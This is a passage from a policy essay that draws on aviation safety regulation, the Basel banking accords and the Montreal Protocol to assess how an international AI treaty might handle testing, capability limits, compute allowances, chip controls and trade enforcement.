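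The FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and later moved it to Category 2. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the country's airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. FAA ratings from April 2025 show Costa Rica back in Category 1, with Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. The FAA tightened the system in 2022 and now freezes a country's services at their current level as soon as it notifies that country's regulator of its concerns, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*.

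These assessments give governments a reason to pay for proper inspectors, but they also affect competition. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, but American airlines could add as many flights to Mexico as the two countries' agreement allowed. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, regardless of its own safety record. The common standard limits abuse because the FAA must identify failures against ICAO's criteria, but the United States still decides whether a rival country has met them.

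### Fixed fares under common safety rules

Countries at the Chicago conference did not agree on how airlines should compete. The preamble to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) calls for air services based on "equality of opportunity", but the treaty also directs ICAO to prevent "economic waste caused by unreasonable competition". The United States had wanted airlines to choose their own routes and schedules. Britain, whose airlines were much weaker after the war, wanted controls. The treaty therefore requires an airline to get a country's permission before starting a scheduled service there.

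Pairs of governments then traded routes. In 1946 the United States and Britain agreed that airlines would jointly propose fares through their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), subject to both governments' approval. Many other countries copied the arrangement. IATA's members could not compete on price, so they competed on comfort until IATA restricted that too. In 1958 they seriously disputed how elaborate a sandwich an airline could serve in economy.

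The American domestic market had similar controls. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. The Board did not do this for safety. Congress had given responsibility for safety rules to the FAA in 1958, so a company could meet every safety rule and still be refused permission to offer scheduled service.

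Airlines that flew only within California followed the FAA's safety rules but were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control. In the mid-1970s, a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco (338 miles) cost about $19, while a flight between Chicago and Minneapolis (339 miles) cost about $39. California's good weather and busy routes probably explain part of the gap, but the safety rules don't, because they were the same on both routes.

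### What happened after 1978

Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Over the next few years, airlines gained the freedom to choose their domestic routes and fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled both, closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to regulate safety. The European Union opened its market in stages between 1987 and 1997 and also kept its safety rules.

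The US Government Accountability Office found in *Airline Deregulation* (2006) that the median US airfare fell by almost 40% after inflation between 1980 and 2005, while the average number of competitors on a route rose from 2.2 to 3.5. Fares fell less on short and lightly travelled routes.

Deregulation caused only part of the decline in fares, which had already been falling as jets replaced propeller aircraft. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Entry was also less lasting than the early figures suggested, because most of the airlines that started after 1978 failed or merged. Four airlines now carry more than two thirds of domestic traffic. Their advantages include control of scarce airport slots and gates, large route networks and loyalty schemes, none of which comes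 from the safety rules.

Flying meanwhile became much safer. The table uses worldwide estimates by Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT.

| Period | Boardings for each passenger killed | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
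| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

These figures are evidence against the prediction that airlines would make flying more dangerous by cutting safety to survive a price war. They do not show that competition made flying safer, because they cover the whole world, including countries that kept tight economic controls, and because much of the improvement came from better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or aircraft. Safety might have improved even faster without price competition.

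Competition did strain the weakest parts of the system. Deregulation moved passengers from large airlines to small commuter airlines, which followed looser safety rules and had more accidents. The FAA did not apply the stricter rules to commuter aircraft with ten or more seats until the mid-1990s. In May 1996 a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline less than three years old, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline's maintenance contractor, ValuJet's poor supervision of it, and the FAA. A regulator that admits new competitors needs more inspectors, and an exemption that makes entry cheaper for small firms can lead to fatal accidents.

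An airline cartel operated under common safety standards for three decades, and airlines also competed under such standards when governments allowed it. This record weakens both the claim that common AI rules would produce fair competition and the claim that they would prevent competition. Controls on routes and fares did far more than safety standards to determine how airlines competed. A separate agency ran those controls, so Congress could abolish them without changing the safety rules.

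### Why two companies build most large airliners

Aircraft manufacturing seems to fit this argument much less well. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Before an airline can fly a new design, a regulator must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets its safety rules. Getting one takes years of analysis and flight tests, and a company that has never done it is at a serious disadvantage.

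Mitsubishi's regional jet is the clearest case of certification keeping a company out of the market. The Japanese company launched the project in 2008 and planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2013. It redesigned parts of the plane to satisfy regulators, repeatedly delayed delivery and cancelled the project in 2023. Mitsubishi admitted it had not understood how complicated certification was, but also cited a weak market.

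Other companies left the business even though their aircraft were certified. Lockheed stopped making its certified wide-body airliner, the TriStar, in the 1980s because it sold too few. McDonnell Douglas had several certified models when it merged with Boeing in 1997. Canada certified Bombardier's C Series in 2015, after the company had spent more than $5 billion on it. Boeing then asked the American government for protection, and officials proposed duties of almost 300%. Bombardier gave Airbus control of the programme without receiving any cash.

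Production costs also favour the established makers. A traditional industry rule of thumb is that labour per aircraft falls by about 20% each time total output doubles, so a newcomer's tenth aircraft takes about 4.4 times as much labour as an established maker's thousandth. The newcomer must also pay for a worldwide network of spare parts and mechanics. Airbus overcame these costs with large loans from European governments. It met the same American certification rules as everyone else, so certification did not stop a new company that had enough money.

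Certification probably adds to concentration in aircraft manufacturing but is not its main cause. It matters more for a foreign newcomer. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but a European airline cannot register one until Europe's regulator approves the design. In 2025 the regulator said this would take another three to six years. The Chicago Convention helps airlines more than manufacturers, because it requires states to recognise the certificates of visiting aircraft but does not require them to approve foreign designs for their own airlines.

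### The Boeing 737 MAX

Having only two manufacturers did not make either of them cautious. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing answered in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, and advertised that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed the training.

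The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development Boeing made it about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know this. The company also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

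Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the engineers who understand a new system best usually work for the company that built it. The FAA erred by delegating so much of the work on a system that could crash the plane and having so few people check that work.

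Airbus and Boeing formally had the same safety duties, but weak checks let Boeing gain a commercial advantage by treating a major change as a minor one, as one would expect from the two-firm example.

The crashes also made countries less willing to accept each other's safety approvals. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Similarly, if one country's regulator approved a dangerous model under an AI treaty, its partners might stop trusting any of its approvals, and careful companies based there would have to repeat their tests abroad.

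### Basel's 8% rule

Banking tests a different part of the argument, because equal competition was a stated aim of its common standard. The standard concerns capital, which is mostly money shareholders have paid in and profits the bank has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, but it costs a bank more than deposits do.

Suppose two banks in different countries each have $4 billion of capital. One country requires capital equal to 4% of loans, so its bank can lend $100 billion. The other requires 8%, so its bank can lend $50 billion. The first bank can make half as much profit on each loan and still earn the same total, so it can charge lower interest and will win customers from the second.

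The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) was meant to remove this advantage. Central banks and regulators from twelve countries wanted to make the banking system sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality" between international banks. They required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, at least half of it core capital, and gave them until the end of 1992 to comply. A loan to a company has a weight of 100%, a home mortgage 50% and a loan to the government of a rich country zero, so a $100 loan of each kind requires $8, $4 and $0 of capital.

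Conditions remained unequal under the accord. Countries could set higher minimums, and the committee acknowledged that different tax and accounting rules might distort comparisons between banks. The accord also could not remove the advantage of a bank whose government seemed sure to rescue it.

### Who paid for equal rules

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians intended the accord to move income from Japanese banks to American ones, not to benefit everyone.

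The motive for a common capital standard came from the Latin American debt crisis. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of their own capital. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund more money to deal with the crisis but wanted banks to hold more capital in return. The banks objected that this would help their Japanese rivals, which had lower requirements. Congress therefore tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, so that the rivals would face them too. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, and other countries had to consider whether their banks might lose access to New York and London. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the others accepted a common rule only after the United States had used this market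 power to rule out the old arrangement.

This is good evidence that common rules can be used against rivals, but a rule may cost a rival more because the rival was taking more risk. Japanese banks held little capital, and their losses in the 1990s suggest that they needed more. The accord's cost to them is also hard to measure. They had won a concession that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as supplementary capital. Japanese share prices then fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992, which would have hurt the banks under almost any rule.

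A common AI testing rule could have a similar origin. If American developers already ran a test and Chinese developers did not, American politicians might, partly for that reason, support a treaty requiring it. The test could still be worth having if it detected a real danger.

### Models that large banks could afford

Risk weights gave banks a way around the rule. Oatley points out that a loan to a company with the best credit rating needed as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan.

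The committee's second accord, Basel II, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. Large and small banks had fought over this during the negotiations. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened in Germany after 2007. To use the models, a bank needed an expensive risk management system and its supervisor's approval, so only the largest banks adopted them.

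The supervisor approved the models for one group of loans at a time, which allowed a comparison using companies that had borrowed from two large banks. At one bank, the estimated chance of default already determined how much capital the bank needed, and at the other it did not yet. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital, which reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, so they probably knew that the loans were no safer.

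Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for loans under the models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. This is unusually direct evidence that a complicated safety rule can help large firms take business from small ones while making the large firms less safe. However, the study covers one country and does not show that small banks closed.

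Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own models could lower its capital requirement. An American proposal from 2023 set the floor at 72.5% of the standard calculation, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). If the standard method required $100 million and the bank's model only $50 million, the bank would need $72.5 million. The floor still leaves a large bank with some advantage, but it limits what the bank can gain by underestimating risk.

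### A standard without legal force

The Basel banking standards are soft law. The Basel Committee's *Charter* says its decisions "do not have legal force", although members promise to write its standards into their own law. *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* records that American agencies made the 1988 accord binding through rules they completed in 1989. Oatley counted more than 100 countries that had adopted the accord by about 2000, most of them without a seat on the committee.

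The first accord spread quickly partly because the United States wanted it, but the country has hesitated over the latest one, which the committee finished in 2017. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, abandoned them after strong opposition from banks, and made a second full attempt in March 2026, according to Simpson Thacher. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* notes that the new version would be mandatory only for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise it on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

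Other governments did not want their banks to go first. Britain postponed its version to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable, and the EU delayed the part that covers trading for similar reasons. The United States has meanwhile moved towards lower requirements, and neither its changes nor the delays broke a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that recent and proposed US rules would together cut core capital by 5.6% to 7.9%.

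### What AI rules could copy

An AI treaty that put its test methods in annexes could copy ICAO's procedure for changing them. A state that rejected a method would file a difference, and other states could then refuse to recognise its approvals. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify national regulators would fit this system well.

ICAO typically takes about two years to move a standard from proposal to adoption, which would be too slow for AI. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release six in that time. Aviation can tolerate the delay because its engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail. When a wing breaks, investigators recover the pieces and regulators can order the same repair on every similar plane. AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure many dangerous abilities, and they cannot wait to learn from a series of catastrophes. Early AI standards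 would therefore need short review periods, and it would be safer for a test to expire after about a year than to stay in force until the council replaced it.

Capability thresholds could have the same problem as Basel's internal models. If a developer's own evaluation decides whether its model is dangerous enough to need outside inspection, the developer gains by finding less danger, and a large laboratory can afford a more elaborate evaluation than a start-up can. A floor would help here too. A regulator could require outside inspection of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whatever the developer's own tests found.

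Neither industry offers much support for a limit on capability. An aircraft maker may build the most efficient plane it can, as long as the plane is safe, and a bank may grow as large as its capital allows. The closest case in aviation is the 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which was a response to noise. It ended competition on speed in that market, though airlines continued to compete on price. A pacing rule would restrict the quality on which frontier developers compete most, so the history of airline safety is a reason to expect rivalry to survive common tests but not a common limit on capability.

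## Whether outsiders can undercut members: the ozone treaty

Britain and the EU delayed parts of the latest Basel standard because they did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks. AI rules could stall for the same reason. If only some states bind their developers, companies elsewhere can sell untested or more powerful models to customers in those states. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced a similar problem and largely solved it, partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

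### Free riding and self-enforcing treaties

The ozone layer shields everyone from ultraviolet light, including people in countries that do nothing to protect it. Economists say a country is free riding when it enjoys such a benefit and leaves the cost to others.

Suppose each of ten countries can adopt a safety rule that sets it back by 4 and benefits each of the ten by 1. If all of them adopt it, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. A country that drops out still gains 9 from the others' rules and loses nothing, so every country has a reason to leave. If all ten leave, none of them gains anything. This is the two-firm dilemma again, except that no regulator can fine the countries that leave.

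The economist Scott Barrett argues that treaties must be self-enforcing, meaning that states join, comply and punish others only when doing so is in their own interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of such treaties, and in both, the treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource. Large gains from cooperation often come with a strong temptation to free ride. Only a stiff punishment would deter free riding, but punishing another country usually hurts the punisher too.

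Governments can avoid the difficulty by agreeing to very little. Barrett (2008) observes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that nearly every country had joined the 1992 climate convention and compliance was perfect, because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. For the same reason, a long list of signatures on an AI declaration is weak evidence of success.

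A trade restriction can make joining worthwhile. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal costs an outsider 0.5. Joining still costs a country a net 3, because it pays 4 and gets back 1 from its own rule. With four members, staying out costs only 2, so the country stays out. With seven, staying out costs 3.5, so it joins. Once more than six countries are in, every remaining country has a reason to join, but a treaty that starts with four may never grow.

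The members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, leakage, the movement of production from members to outsiders, made the ozone threat believable. If members had cut production but kept trading with outsiders, foreign factories would have made the same chemicals and taken the business of the members' companies. Restricting that trade protected both those companies and the ozone layer.

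### Limits on production and trade

The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required industrialised countries to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from the middle of 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It required only a freeze on halons, from 1992.

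These limits applied to consumption as well as production. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80. A country therefore could not comply by closing its factories and importing the same amount from an outsider. From 1993, exports to outsiders no longer reduced a country's consumption. If the 30 tonnes went to an outsider, the country's consumption would count as 110 tonnes, leaving less of its limit for its own customers.

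The treaty restricted imports from non-parties in three stages. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals within a year of the treaty taking effect. They would then ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Finally, they would consider banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts found this last ban impracticable, and the parties never adopted it. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

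A non-party could avoid the import bans if it reported its data and the members found that it complied fully. The restrictions therefore penalised free riding more than not signing. Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough.

Small producers could also transfer production rights between countries. Two countries that made 10,000 and 6,000 tonnes in 1986 would be limited to 5,000 and 3,000 after the halving. They could close one factory and make all 8,000 tonnes in the other, rather than run both half-empty. That saves money without harming the ozone layer, but it leaves customers with one fewer producer.

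### Delays and money for developing countries

Developing countries argued that rich countries had emitted almost all the CFCs in the atmosphere and that they needed the chemicals for their own development. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* explains that a ten-year delay was needed to bring them into the treaty. A developing country qualified for the delay only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. A country of 50 million people could therefore use up to 15,000 tonnes a year.

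The 1987 text only promised to help developing countries find money and substitutes. A 1990 amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion.

The threat of trade restrictions and the offer of money together brought India into the treaty. India was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett adds that the payments made the threat of sanctions fairer, since some countries would otherwise have had to pay for something they had little interest in. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and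 Russia complied.

An AI treaty could offer poorer states free testing, and perhaps computing power, in exchange for joining. Giving them ten extra years to comply would be much riskier than it was for CFCs, because a developer could move to one of those states and train several generations of models there before the rules applied.

### Tightening without a new ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the states in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. These changes, called adjustments, normally bind every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify them. A party that objects to an adjustment can only comply or withdraw, whereas a state that objects to a new aviation standard can give notice that its own rules will differ. The US Senate approved the treaty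 by 83 votes to 0 in 1988 despite this rule.

The parties used this power quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and at Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments took effect ten months later, in September 1993. Adding new chemicals usually took longer because it required an amendment, which countries had to ratify.

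An AI treaty could use adjustments to change a capability threshold. If votes on adjustments depended on computing power, as votes under the ozone treaty once depended on CFC consumption, the United States could probably block any change alone. In 1990 the ozone parties replaced their consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. The same rule in an AI treaty would give developing countries more influence than the leading developers' governments might accept.

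### Participation and results

The treaty now has 198 parties, which is every country in the world. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, credits it with phasing out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, or roughly 1.8 million tonnes after weighting each chemical by the damage it does. Most of the remainder is hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging group that replaced some CFCs. *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2025) reports that China had phased out 628,000 tonnes by the end of 2024, half of the developing countries' total.

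Some economists suspected that countries had promised only what they would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. India's change of plans also suggests that it did.

### DuPont and the market for substitutes

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had resisted regulation since scientists first warned about the chemicals in 1974, and it scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it supported an international limit, but early in March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere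 too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty. The substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. An American law alone would have restricted DuPont but not its European and Japanese rivals. A treaty restricted them all and created a worldwide market for the substitutes. Barrett notes that the CFC makers were best placed to develop these. Profit probably explains DuPont's change in 1986 better than its change in 1988, which came only days after the new evidence.

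The treaty named the chemicals countries had to give up but not their replacements, which left room for companies that had never made CFCs. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaners or redesigned their processes so circuit boards needed no cleaning. In 1993 Foron, a struggling East German appliance maker, began selling refrigerators cooled by ordinary hydrocarbons, and larger German manufacturers soon copied it. If the treaty had required DuPont's preferred substitute, Foron's refrigerator might have been illegal. An AI rule leaves similar room for new competitors if it requires a result, such as resistance to misuse, rather than a particular laboratory's method.

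### What an entrant pays for allowances

Each country had to divide its limit among companies. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave producers and importers free allowances in proportion to their 1986 output and imports. They could use the allowances or sell them. A new producer had no 1986 output, so it had to buy allowances from a competitor.

Suppose an established firm made 60,000 tonnes a year at a cost of $1,500 a tonne and sold them for $1,700 a tonne, a profit of $12 million. The rule then halves every firm's output, and the shortage raises the price to $4,000. The firm now earns $2,500 on each of 30,000 tonnes, or $75 million, more than six times its earlier profit.

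A new firm with the same production cost would pay up to $2,500 for an allowance, the price at which it makes no profit. At that price, it would have to pay its rivals $12.5 million to make 5,000 tonnes. The regulator could use a tax or an auction to change who gets this money.

| How firms get allowances | Established firm's profit per tonne | Entrant's profit per tonne | Government's income per tonne |
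|---|---|---|---|
| Free to established firms | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Free to established firms, with a $2,000 tax on each tonne | $500 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Auction open to everyone | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |

The tax lowers the price of an allowance to $500, but the entrant then owes $2,000 in tax, so it still pays $2,500 in total. The tax mainly takes away the established firm's windfall. It also helps an entrant short of cash, which can pay most of the money as it sells the product. An entrant that could make the chemical for $1,200 would earn $300 a tonne in all three cases, so an efficient newcomer could still compete if someone sold it allowances.

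American officials expected the free allowances to bring producers billions of dollars. Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals from January 1990, partly to capture this windfall. The tax started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, more than the chemicals had cost. Congress also taxed imported products that contained the chemicals or were made with them, so that foreign manufacturers would not gain an advantage.

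A limit on the total computing power used to train AI would raise the same problem. If a government gave out allowances based on last year's use, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would receive most of them, and a newcomer would have to buy allowances from its rivals. The leaders might refuse to sell at any reasonable price, because keeping out a competitor could be worth more to them than the allowance. AI allowances could also last indefinitely and grow more valuable, whereas CFC allowances fell to zero within a few years. An auction would be fairer, but the richest developers could outbid everyone else, so a regulator might also reserve a share for new firms.

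### How far AI resembles CFCs

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals that caused it was fairly cheap, and their makers could profit from the change. Frontier AI is comparable in that a small number of companies train the models, just as a small number made most of the world's CFCs.

Chemical makers could sell substitutes for the products the ozone treaty phased out, but AI developers would not always have an equivalent. The treaty is a better precedent for testing rules than for pacing rules, which stop developers at a capability limit and leave them no replacement for the better model they give up. A developer that must test its model still has a model to sell afterwards, and customers may pay more for one that has passed.

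CFCs also had little military value, apart from a few specialised uses. A country that kept making them gained cheap refrigerators, while a country that ignores an AI limit might gain better weapons or cyberattacks. In the ten-country example, suppose that staying out also brings a military advantage worth 5. A country would then gain 8 by staying out, before any trade penalty, and even nine members could impose a penalty of only 4.5. They would need a harsher restriction, which would probably hurt them more too, so outsiders would be less likely to believe that members would impose it.

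Limits on CFCs are also easier to enforce than limits on AI models would be. Many people smuggled CFCs in the 1990s, but they had to move every cylinder, whereas a copy of a model's weights can cross a border in minutes and serve any number of users. CFCs can also be detected in the air, while no comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China.

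Governments disagree about AI's dangers much more than they now disagree about ozone, but when the ozone treaty was signed in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty began with a 50% cut in CFCs, required experts to review it at least every four years, and became stricter as the evidence improved. Governments that doubt the largest AI risks could accept a modest first step on the same terms.

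### Where the United States and China stand

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would discuss AI's risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same terms (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026) but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither side promised to limit what its developers may build. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

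Before the leaders' next meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

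Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. But they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

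China is friendlier to international institutions. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussing an AI governance body within the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These proposals would give developing countries more of a voice and more access to the technology, and they put pressure on American export controls, but they do not commit China to limiting its own frontier models. China would probably join negotiations, given its support for the UN, but that support does not show that it would accept strict duties.

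Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol put too many gases and industries into one agreement, which was then only as strong as its most weakly enforced part. His paper *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* favours agreements that each cover one sector and tie obligations to trade access. His advice suggests that the two governments could use the little they agree on to set tests of whether AI helps with biological weapons, without first settling whether to slow the race.

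### Chips as the trade lever

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a controlled chemical. They are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, so governments can restrict who buys them. The United States already restricts sales to China, but for a different purpose. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the second-tier H200. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs as a threat to the improved relationship.

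The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions encouraged countries to join because joining lifted those restrictions for them. American export controls give China no such incentive, since it could accept every safety test that Washington asked for and still not receive the best chips. An American government could offer those chips in return for accepting the tests, but it would have to give up part of the advantage that the controls are meant to protect.

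The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. If a country gets 40 units of new computing power a year from imported chips and 60 from its own, losing the imports would cut the total by 40%. If its own production doubled, the same loss would cut the total by 25%. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

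Withholding chips would work better against smaller states. A country that makes no advanced chips and wants to attract developers with loose rules could lose nearly all its new computing power if chip-making countries refused to supply it. The United States and China could stop other countries from becoming havens this way if they first agreed on a rule between themselves, but neither could easily force the other to agree by withholding chips.

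### Market access and open-weight models

Members could instead bar outsiders' AI from their markets, much as Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified states. The three stages of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions show how much of this trade in AI a government could control.

| Ozone treaty | AI equivalent | Could members enforce a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical | A model | Mostly, if the developer hosts it; hardly, if anyone can download it |
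| A product containing the chemical | An app or robot with the model inside | Partly, if sellers must declare which model they use |
| A product made with the chemical | A drug, design or program that the model helped to create | Almost never |

Much of AI's economic value will probably be in the last row, which the ozone experts judged impracticable even for CFCs.

Open weights weaken the threat of a trade ban in another way. A CFC maker lost sales when members banned imports from outsiders, but a company that gives its model away loses no income when members block downloads. It would still lose paying customers in member countries who use the model on its servers. Members could also forbid their own cloud companies and large businesses to run a model that had not passed the common tests. That would keep most commercial use within the rules, but it would hurt start-ups that rely on free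 models.

Free models also make it easier for a small state to stay outside. Even if every member refused to sell it AI services, its companies could build on downloaded models, including those published by the members' own developers. A trade restriction would affect that state mainly through its chip supply and its other exports.

### World Trade Organization rules

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbid a member to ban goods from one country while admitting the same goods from another. In 1999 Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions obviously broke this principle, although no government had complained. So many countries joined the treaty that few were left outside it to complain. An AI treaty without China or the United States would leave out a government with reason to object and the power to retaliate.

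WTO rules allow exceptions, including measures necessary to protect human life or health, unless they discriminate arbitrarily. The nearest example is an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles. WTO judges ruled against the ban in 1998, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries and expected the others to copy its own programme. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed other methods that worked about as well. An AI treaty would therefore be legally safer if it admitted any foreign model that passed equivalent tests, whether or not the developer's home state had joined. The ozone treaty has a similar exemption for outsiders that comply. Admitting these models would also keep careful foreign developers in the market and give customers more choice.

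A government could claim the exception for essential security interests instead. The United States did so after China challenged its chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and it insists that the WTO cannot review such claims. A WTO panel had rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, ruling that it could check whether an emergency in international relations existed. A hosted model is a service rather than a good, and the WTO's rules on services restrict governments mainly in sectors they have promised to open.

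In practice the WTO could do little to stop a determined group of members. Its appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing. Retaliation is a greater risk, and Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions could start a trade war if other countries think the underlying agreement is unfair. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many electronic components, so it could retaliate against an AI trade ban by restricting exports, without filing a WTO complaint.

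## Whether inspection exposes trade secrets: nuclear, chemical and biological rules

To check compliance with an AI treaty, inspectors would probably have to enter data centres, read records and question engineers, and a rival might pay a great deal for what they learned. For example, if a developer had to prove that it trained a model with less computing power than the treaty allowed, its records might also show how it chose its data and which shortcuts made the training cheap.

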